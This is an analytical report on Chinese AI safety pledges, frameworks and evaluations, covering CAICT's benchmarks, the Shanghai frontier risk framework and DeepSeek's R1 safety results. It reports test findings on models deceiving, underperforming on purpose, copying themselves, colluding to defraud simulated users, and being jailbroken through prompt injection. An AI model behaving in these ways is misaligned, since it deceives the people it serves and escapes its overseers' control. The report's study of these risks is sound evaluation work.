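Suppose a company's red team finds, a week before launch, that a new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. A Seoul signatory that had kept its promises would have a published risk threshold, and would have to hold the model back if it could not bring the risk below it. An AIIA signatory would already have kept its promise by running the test, and could add a filter, mention the risk in the model's documentation and launch on schedule.

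The omission was probably deliberate. The two texts overlap closely in places. Both call for companies to publish each model's abilities, limitations and suitable uses, and both include the hope that AI will help with society's greatest challenges. CAICT's drafters evidently knew the Seoul text, and CAICT soon began referring signatories to American frameworks that contain thresholds. An innocent explanation is that a pledge meant for telecoms operators and facial recognition companies as well as DeepSeek could hardly require each of them to set a limit for bioweapons knowledge. But the drafters could have added a clause for frontier developers alone.

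DeepSeek promised in the AIIA commitments to red-team its models rigorously before release. Within a month it released R1, which then failed to block any of the 50 harmful requests in Cisco's test. This does not show that DeepSeek broke the pledge, because it may have red-teamed R1, seen poor results and released it anyway, which the commitments do not forbid.

### The revision of July 2025

CAICT presented the revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another think tank under the industry ministry. All four belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its eight founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and none is an AI company.

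CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions, and it does not itself test models, although some of its members do, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It was not built to enforce anything, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Huo Fupeng, an official from China's economic planning agency, said at the July conference that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government", the first public confirmation of that support by an official.

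The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and reducing risks, as well as public education and training.

The revision also drops part of the sixth commitment, which in 2024 had promised research on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The last of these was the pledge's only reference to systems escaping control. Concordia AI judged that the new version puts slightly more weight on frontier safety but does not define the risks it means. That seems right for misuse, but on loss of control the revised text is weaker than the original.

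It is also doubtful whether any company has promised the new parts. The opening of CnAISDA's text attributes the commitments to the association's members, but the text lists no signatories. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to implement the framework, so it evidently expected them to follow the new text. But the 22 signatories CAICT counted in January 2026 were those of the December 2024 pledge, and it described the July framework separately.

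The five newcomers among the 22 are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is known for a frontier model, so their joining is little evidence for or against the charge of recklessness. Moonshot had still not signed.

### What the companies disclosed

Companies rarely report publicly on how they are keeping voluntary promises, and CAICT deserves credit that 18 of them did so in July 2025. A website run by CAICT and the alliance presents the results as 43 typical practices arranged under the six commitments. According to CAICT, they cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency responses, among other subjects. Concordia AI reviewed the site and found the summaries relatively generic, with little insight into what any individual company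 does.

CAICT's January report shows the level of detail better because it describes some practices by company. The clearest example is iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software and language models. iFlytek reviews the code of its model-training platform, the interfaces customers use to access its models, and its web administration pages. Its testers also try to break into these systems, looking for weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web form, and functions that outsiders could call without permission. The example corresponds to the pledge's fourth commitment, on infrastructure, though CAICT does not link it to the July disclosures.

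This work is useful and more specific than a promise of appropriate measures, but any careful software company does it, whether or not it builds AI. The report does not include how many weaknesses iFlytek found, how often it looks for them, or when it started. Without a starting date, outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge changed iFlytek's conduct or prompted it to describe what it was already doing.

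The report's other examples are similar. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and services, and Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software components for known vulnerabilities. None of the report's examples of good practice comes from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and none describes a signatory testing whether its model could help make a weapon, which was the subject of the accusation by Anthropic's executives.

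As far as CAICT's account shows, nobody has independently checked the disclosures. The report describes verification as a future step, in which sandbox trials and work with third parties could confirm that what companies disclose is true and effective. CAICT is well placed to do this but not wholly detached, since the report's preface thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their help.

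### Was DeepSeek absent from a second round?

AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If so, the Chinese developer under most suspicion would have backed out just as the pledge began to mention misuse. A reader replied that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek had reported on its practice in July 2025.

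CAICT's announcement of the revised framework names the institutes that presented it but no companies, so it omits Alibaba and Tencent as well as DeepSeek. If "second round" means the five companies that joined later, DeepSeek was not among them because it had already signed. Concordia AI found that the website listed the newcomers alongside the original 17, and the total was still 22 in January 2026, so no company had left unless another had replaced it. CAICT's report from that month covers the 2024 pledge, the disclosures and the July framework but mentions no other signing. Reports published abroad don't mention a second round either. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, the original number.

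The reader's claim that DeepSeek reported on its practice is less certain. CAICT's January report gives the number of companies that did so but doesn't name them. Eighteen of the 22 reported, so DeepSeek could be one of the four that did not. If "follow-up work" meant the July framework, the reader also undersold it, because the framework changed the text. On the public evidence, DeepSeek signed in December 2024 and is still a signatory, and nobody has shown that it turned down a later request to sign.

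### How CAICT tests models

CAICT and the alliance have run a programme called AI Safety Benchmark since April 2024, and outside testing of this kind adds weight to companies' pledge to test their own models. CAICT says that more than 30 organisations take part and that the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model in the text it is given. The items fall under three headings: legal red lines and minimum standards, data security, and social ethics.

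The published results have varied in scope. The first round included traits such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding that CAICT had also been testing the safety of models that write code.

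To build the coding test, CAICT's researchers turn fragments of real open-source software into risky requests, then add tricks to get past a model's refusals. The set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 13 attack methods. In July 2025 CAICT published ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai's GLM family. It rated one model "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

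Most of the published results do not name the model, but the totals imply that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high. Eleven of the 15 models received those ratings, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The totals are not enough to determine how any DeepSeek or Z.ai model was rated. Z.ai's four models, for example, could have received all four of the better ratings or none of them.

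CAICT, a Chinese institution with close ties to the state, found that most of the models it tested from three signatories carried at least a medium risk when someone tried to misuse them to write code. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output at triple its usual rate when attacked. Cisco had found the same kind of weakness in R1. The ratings do not show that Chinese models are worse than American ones, because all 15 models rated were Chinese.

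Anonymity makes the results much less useful to outsiders. A business choosing a coding model cannot tell which two are high-risk, and a journalist cannot ask their makers what they have fixed. The makers can presumably learn their own results, so the tests may still lead to fixes, and the companies may cooperate only if they are not named. CAICT does sometimes name a model. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering, and called this a new type of content security risk.

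For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models and other products, planned to test them in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The subjects include coding models, AI smartphones, the platforms on which companies build models, and automated tests of AI agents. Publicising the results would be an improvement if they name the companies. But a company that expects a bad result need not register, and a list of certificates would show only which companies passed.

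CAICT was also extending its tests to "Skills", packaged modules that let AI agents use outside tools and data. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the state engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports that CAICT began this work on 21 April 2026, with more than 70 test items under 15 indicators, covering whether a Skill runs reliably, stays under control and complies with the rules. Buyers of AI products will want to know these things, but the tests do not show whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or whether it would be safe to publish its weights.

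### Whose trust the pledge seeks

The pledge's wording suggests its audience. The China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 English text describes commitments to self-discipline as key to earning "the trust of the global community". The 2025 revision was published in Chinese and English side by side. Its English version describes self-discipline as a foundation for gaining the trust "of the international community", while the Chinese version describes it as a key to gaining 社会信任, the trust of society. A Chinese reader would naturally take that to mean the public at home.

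This could be an accident of translation, since the 2025 English text is mostly the 2024 text with small changes. But someone revised this sentence, replacing "global" with "international", and kept the reference to a foreign audience. The simplest reading is that CAICT wanted the pledge to reassure both audiences.

CAICT certainly had a domestic audience in mind. The preface to its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the same month as the pledge, presents practical risk measures as a necessary response to society's concerns. CAICT also advertised foreign approval at home, telling readers of its Chinese announcement of the 2025 framework that foreign colleagues at the conference had highly praised China's voluntary commitments.

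Judging by the dates, the 2025 revision looks more like an answer to foreign critics than the original 2024 pledge does. The original came before R1, and so before the charge of recklessness took its present form, although it was published seven weeks before the Paris summit, where China would want something to show. The revision was released six months after R1, at a conference whose guests included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It added misuse and international cooperation, both of which foreign critics cared about.

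Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, on the day he presented the framework, warned the conference that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework does not mention these weapons, so a company could accept all of it without agreeing to test for these risks.

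## The Shanghai frontier risk framework, July 2025

At the Shanghai conference where CAICT presented the revised pledge in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which deals directly with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Clark criticised DeepSeek for not having this kind of document. But neither organisation is one of the companies that foreign critics accuse of recklessness, and no company has to follow the framework.

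### Who wrote it

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute and a member of CnAISDA. It trains some models, but the accusations concern other developers' models. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, describes itself as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety. It also writes much of the English-language commentary on Chinese AI policy. Concordia AI called the framework, which it helped write, China's first comprehensive one for severe AI risks.

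The framework grew out of the "45-degree law", an idea that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in 2024. The law holds that AI safety should advance at the same pace as capability, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) added warning thresholds that a model would reach before it became dangerous, and presented them as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. At the 2025 conference Huo Fupeng, the planning official who confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, cited the idea as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

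The laboratory also ran some of its tests on Inspect, a program written by the UK's AI Security Institute, and took its hacking puzzles from CyBench, an American benchmark. For biology, the framework prescribes two other American benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Foreign researchers can therefore compare the results with their own, which they can't do with CAICT's benchmark.

### How it works

A developer following the framework would go through six stages:

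1. It identifies the risks, in four groups: deliberate misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks, which arise when many AI systems interact.
2. It sets thresholds. A red line is an outcome that the developer must not allow, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one.
3. It analyses the model before development, before release and afterwards, looking for those warnings.
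4. It evaluates the results and places the model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk.
5. It reduces the risk and tests again until what remains is acceptable.
6. It governs the whole process through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

A developer may release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The developer must suspend development or release of a red model until the risk comes down. The Seoul commitments include this promise to stop, but CAICT left it out of the Chinese pledge.

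The framework bases its lines on the combination of the setting in which people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and what the model can do. A model that explains software flaws poses a modest risk when a company's security team uses it and a greater one on a criminal's own servers, although its abilities are the same.

The red lines leave a lot to judgement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Any good biology tutor lowers those barriers slightly, so the developer has to decide how much is too much. Anthropic's threshold for weapons also relies on judgement, but it specifies that the help must be significant and what kind of person receives it. Even with benchmarks, somebody has to decide which score corresponds to the forbidden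 outcome.

### Cyber offence, from threat to decision

Shanghai AI Lab applied the method to 18 models in a companion technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For cyber offence, it considered the threat of a moderately skilled criminal using a model as an assistant to exploit known vulnerabilities, and the threat of a model carrying out the attack itself with very little human guidance.

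To measure the first threat, the testers used 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions, where players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model worked through a Linux computer with hacking tools and internet access, and had one run at each puzzle, with at most 30 messages and three guesses. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 10 of the 40, the most of any model. OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 9 each, but a gap of one puzzle is too small to show a real difference. Nearly all the puzzles the models solved had taken the fastest human competitors 11 minutes or less, but one had taken 42 minutes and another 132.

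The test of the second threat had 15 tasks. In nine, the model had to exploit a single known vulnerability. Three hid vulnerable machines among others or presented several at once. Two put a firewall in the way. The last was a full chain, in which the attacker had to break into one network and use what it found there to enter a second. Models had up to five attempts at each task, and the testers weighted the results into a score out of 100:

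| Model | Puzzles solved, out of 40 | Autonomous attack score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 41.7 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7 | 10.0 |

R1 was level with the best American models on isolated puzzles but well behind them on realistic attacks. Nine of the 13 open-weight models scored zero on the realistic attacks, and no model completed the full attack chain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and Qwen3-32B got into the first network but failed to reach the second. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-configured one.

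The laboratory concluded that none of the 18 models had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, so all were in the green zone and their developers could release them with routine monitoring. If a later model completed the chain and testers judged that it had crossed the yellow line, a developer that kept the model on its own servers would check who its customers were, filter requests and answers, and monitor the model's use. If the model also crossed the red line, the developer would have to withhold it.

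The laboratory also concluded more broadly that current ways of making models more capable may inherently make them riskier, but the test supports this less well. Its safety score for the puzzles is 1 minus the share solved, so any model that improves at hacking scores as less safe by definition. The instructions also told each model that it was a top competitor solving a challenge, so the puzzles measured skill and gave little evidence about whether a model would refuse to help a criminal. The green ratings are also out of date. They apply to models available by 10 July 2025, and by August 2026 Z.ai was withholding GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills.

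### What the laboratory found in 18 models

Eight of the models were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek) and ten were American or European. The testers included no model from Z.ai, Moonshot or MiniMax. They also left out the strongest American models then on sale, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the results say little about the frontier itself. The seven risk areas came out as follows:

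| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles and attacking networks alone | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Fixing faulty laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, or underperforming on purpose in tests | Most green, some yellow |
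| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing another goal while developing AI | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some yellow |
| Collusion | Cooperating with other agents to defraud simulated users | No zone assigned |

The laboratory's main finding was that no model had crossed a red line. However, it acknowledged that its simulated environment could not test for the self-replication red line, so its tests could not have found a model that crossed it. Testing for that line would take much larger simulations and the judgement of infrastructure engineers. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory said it needed more detailed work on how attackers might use the models before it could say more.

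Many models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, which is a problem for the framework as a working rule. Taken literally, the framework would put most of the models people already used in mid-2025 under controlled release. Either the line is too low or nearly the whole industry, including American companies, was releasing models too freely. The report does not help readers decide which is true.

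Self-replication is the only area where the report clearly shows how a score determines a risk zone. Testers scored each model on whether an agent running on it would copy itself, and a safety score below 0.4 put the model in the yellow zone. Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, fell below 0.4, while the Llama and Claude models mostly stayed well above it. The laboratory warned that its comparison of open and proprietary models was uneven, because an agent running on a proprietary model has no weights to copy and so needs fewer steps. That would make copying easier for Claude, so it can't explain why Alibaba's models scored lower. The report's summary attributes the yellow results to "certain reasoning models", but its list of models classes Qwen2.5-72B as a standard model.

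Alibaba had already published the weights of both models by then, so the tests could not inform its decision to publish. Under the framework, a yellow model should get a controlled release, but that was no longer possible, and there is no public sign that Alibaba did anything in response.

To test collusion, the laboratory built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. One of Alibaba's models played the ordinary users, and each model under test played the fraudsters, who could message each other privately to plan. R1-0528's fraudsters defrauded 41 of the 100 users, compared with 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6 for o4-mini and 4 for GPT-4o. They also built a phishing website. The laboratory called R1 the "most dangerous" model in this test.

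R1 was not unusually convincing, though. Its private conversations ended in fraud 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4. The laboratory found that R1 was strongly inclined to carry out the fraud, while Claude sometimes refused when the harm was obvious. This finding agrees with the refusal tests by Cisco and Anthropic, and it comes from a Chinese institute that had nothing to gain from chip export controls.

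The laboratory deserves credit for publishing this in English and naming the models. CAICT left most of the names out of its ratings of coding models that same month. If the state-backed laboratory had only wanted to reassure foreign readers, it would not have embarrassed DeepSeek and Alibaba in front of them.

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the technical report, again titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested five of the risk areas. The project's website, AI45Lab, describes it as an incremental update with newer models. The website also offers DeepSafe, a free toolkit with more than 25 sets of safety tests. Version 2.0 of the framework itself followed in July 2026.

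### Adapting it to open weights

The safeguards for yellow models depend on the developer controlling access, which it gives up when it publishes the weights. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to fix this with a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, so one of the companies accused of recklessness has now helped write risk management rules.

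The main recommendation is to set lower thresholds for open-weight models. A capability that is tolerable behind a company's own service may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues explain why by describing four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made jailbreaks to well-resourced groups that can retrain the whole model. An ordinary user can't remove a model's refusals, but once one skilled team has removed them and put the altered model online, anyone can use it. Developers should therefore judge a model by what such a team could get out of it, rather than by how it behaves at release.

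The developer should attack its own model before publishing it, for example by retraining it to help with biological or cyber attacks, and should give auditors full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case testing necessary for open-weight release, and they say the available protections are weak. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data lasts longer because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, but a user can still give the model the missing information.

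The three zones then become choices about publication:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, provided that the risk would remain acceptable even after somebody had removed the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** it uses a staged release or gives access only to vetted researchers, or it offers the model through its own service while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** it suspends the release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only measures by others remain, such as action by the websites that host copies.

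Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of controlled access followed by publication.

The framework answers the serious form of the charge better than either pledge, because it addresses the decision to publish. But it is still hard to hold a developer to the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment", in which a model crosses the threshold when its danger outpaces society's ability to absorb it. Honest developers could disagree about whether the same model crosses that threshold, and a dishonest developer could always claim that society is resilient.

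The recommendation to measure marginal risk also has a strength and a weakness. If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger, so it seems pointless to withhold it. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, the danger can rise a little with each release without any developer being responsible for a large increase. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review the trend periodically. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is vulnerable to this problem because it compares a new model with the strongest existing open-weight one.

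Tse and colleagues left out loss of control, saying there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk. This is debatable, because a company can shut down or repair a misbehaving model on its own servers but not the copies on other people's. They themselves warn that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to game monitoring, can spread to everything built on it.

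### What the government's framework asks

The state has a similar document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260, the standards body behind the registration tests, released the first version on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for later rules, not as law. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

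This document has more authority behind it than the Shanghai one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the project. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that "leading enterprises" also worked on version 2.0 with the government and research organisations.

Version 2.0 gave loss of control a prominent place. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). Wang also listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects. Two months earlier, CAICT had removed the industry pledge's only reference to systems escaping control. The regulator's advisers were evidently more willing to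 raise loss of control than the drafters of a pledge for companies.

Sheehan and Singer found that in version 2.0 the committee asked mainly for stronger assessment of open models. Tse and colleagues describe its more recent requests, citing version 3.0 as the source but calling the text 2.0 in one place. The committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These measures help honest users, but someone planning a cyberattack will ignore a list of prohibited uses, and none of the measures requires developers to test a model with its refusals removed.

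Both documents are advice, but a company has more reason to follow the government's. The Cyberspace Administration runs the registration system and could make its advice a condition of approval, a power Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't have.

### Which companies have a framework

The obvious objection to the Shanghai framework is that a laboratory's document commits no company. It is a guideline for developers to adopt, and none has publicly done so. The entry for the technical report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) on a Tsinghua University web page claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but names no institution or company.

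When METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, none was Chinese. As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek is the only Chinese company to have published a framework since then:

| Company | Own frontier safety framework by 5 December 2026? | Nearest thing to one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Yes, posted on 3 December 2026, but gone from its website a day later | |
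| Z.ai | None found, although promised in Seoul | Co-wrote the open-weight recommendations |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | None found, although promised in Seoul | The Chinese industry pledge |
| Alibaba | None found | Internal red lines on content, data and intellectual property |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent | None found | The Chinese industry pledge |
| Moonshot | None found | None found |

Some of these companies may have internal policies, or documents in Chinese that have escaped notice abroad.

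Z.ai helped write 20 pages of recommendations on how developers should manage open weights, but it still has not published the shorter document it promised under the Seoul commitments. The recommendations contain thresholds in principle, zones and required actions, so Z.ai could meet most of its promise by announcing that it will apply them to its own models and adding its test results. It evidently has people who can do this work, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, which suggests that the company is reluctant to bind itself.

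Employees of other companies have also contributed to recommendations that their employers have not adopted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to shut a system down. Its disclaimer states that the conclusions do not represent any institution's position.

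The Shanghai framework may still have influenced DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy covers the same risks for which version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines, and both documents use the same three levels and the term "red lines". DeepSeek could instead have started from American frameworks, which cover much the same risks. But by December 2026 a Chinese company writing such a policy had a detailed Chinese example to work from, in its own language and with official approval, which it would not have had when R1 came out.

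## DeepSeek's R1 paper in Nature, September 2025

On 17 September 2025 the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model that set off the charge of recklessness. Anyone had been able to download R1 for eight months by then. The paper had gone through peer review, in which independent experts criticise a study and its authors revise it. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through this process, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a news report by Elizabeth Gibney that first appeared in Nature. The paper's supplement compared R1's results on safety tests with those of named American rivals.

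### What the review added

DeepSeek first described R1 in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a preprint posted without outside review. The paper explained how they trained the model, reported its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and listed approaches that had failed, but it had no section on safety.

The Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), has an 83-page supplement that includes a safety report of about 11 pages. Gibney reports that DeepSeek added details about safety in response to the reviewers' comments. The team also described the kinds of data it used and cut back on language that made the model sound human. In the preprint, for example, DeepSeek had celebrated an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an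 algebra problem and started again.

In its exchanges with the reviewers, DeepSeek also answered the accusation that it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by those models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. In the supplement, it specified that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without OpenAI's output.

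DeepSeek seems to have done much of the safety work after R1's release. It took scores for four public benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's independent testing platform, in April 2025. Its safety report also compares R1 throughout with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February. DeepSeek may have tested R1 on its own questions earlier, but the report has no results dated before the release. The supplement therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek red-teamed R1 before release, as it had promised in the Chinese industry pledge.

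### The filter around R1

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and behind the filter that protects its official service. After each round of a conversation, the filter checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question, the answer and 11 safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, which judges whether the answer breaks any of the standards. The system then withdraws the answer if necessary.

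The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals, hacking and fraud, among other things. They also require answers to comply with local policies and laws, and forbid the model from predicting a stock market crash within six months or teaching people how to get around network restrictions. The filter therefore helps meet Chinese content rules for public chatbots, as well as preventing more serious harm.

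DeepSeek reported one result per test for other companies' models, which includes whatever filters the company uses. Those results should be compared with R1's filtered results to judge whose chatbot is safer, while R1's unfiltered results apply to anyone who downloads the model.

### Scores on public benchmarks

DeepSeek used six public sets of test questions. Simple Safety Tests covers matters such as self-harm, fraud and child abuse. BBQ looks for social bias. A set from Anthropic collects attacks that people made on a chatbot, and Do-Not-Answer has requests covering 61 types of risk. XSTest also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. The sixth is HarmBench, from which Cisco drew its 50 requests. Higher scores are safer:

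| Model | HarmBench, as offered by its developer | HarmBench, without DeepSeek's filter | Average of the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | | 96.8 |
| o1 | 84.0 | | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | | 96.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3 | 35.0 | 96.1 |

Only HarmBench clearly separates the models. Their averages on the other five benchmarks are all within about two points of each other. DeepSeek's overall average for R1 with the filter is 95.0, slightly above Claude's 94.6. Without the filter it is 85.9, the lowest of any model in the comparison, and the whole difference comes from HarmBench.

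DeepSeek explained the low HarmBench score by saying that R1 does badly on requests that infringe copyright. For example, it supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. Few people would call that reckless. But this explains only part of the low score, because copyright accounts for only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Even if R1 had failed all of them, it would also have had to fail around half of the rest to score as low as 35.

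R1's written reasoning was another weakness. When DeepSeek tested only the final answers, R1's HarmBench score without the filter rose from 35 to 58. R1 evidently often wrote harmful material in its reasoning before giving an acceptable final answer. CAICT and Ant Group had found the same kind of problem in their joint test.

DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the HarmBench answers because it found that the usual grader, a smaller model, was unreliable. It also counted every refusal by a filter as a safe answer.

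### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote a test of its own, which is more informative because its 28 subjects are grouped by type of harm. Staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each subject and translated them into English, for 1,120 questions in all. GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek preferred a safe answer that explains the danger to a plain refusal. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for each type of harm, and the percentage of all questions that each model refused:

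| Model | Discrimination | Illegal acts | Harm to people | Ethics | All unsafe | All refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 14.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 20.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
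| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 8.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 19.7 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 9.1 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 27.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave about 282 unsafe answers to the 1,120 questions, more than any other model. The filter cut that to about 95, fewer than Claude or o1 gave, but with it R1 refused more than a quarter of the questions. Claude gave almost as few unsafe answers while refusing fewer than 4%.

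DeepSeek's commentary on these figures makes the model it published look safer than it is. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal acts. That is true of R1 with the filter, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. The published model, R1 without the filter, gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the worst result of any model on that type of harm.

DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 languages, partly by sampling, to make a set of 9,330. Each safe answer earned 5 points, each refusal 4 and each unsafe answer none. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points alone and 85.9% with the filter, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. A model that refused every question would earn 80%, so the scoring does little to penalise excessive caution.

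The language test shows that R1's refusals are about equally strong in different languages. Its scores without the filter ranged from 66.8 in Vietnamese to 84.1 in Urdu. GPT-4o fell below 60 in Tibetan and Amharic, and V3 alone did so in Somali. Scored the same way, R1 gets about 74 on the original Chinese and English questions, nearly the same as its average across the 50 languages. This is a good result for R1, because safety training often works less well in languages that are rare in the training data.

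### The jailbreak test

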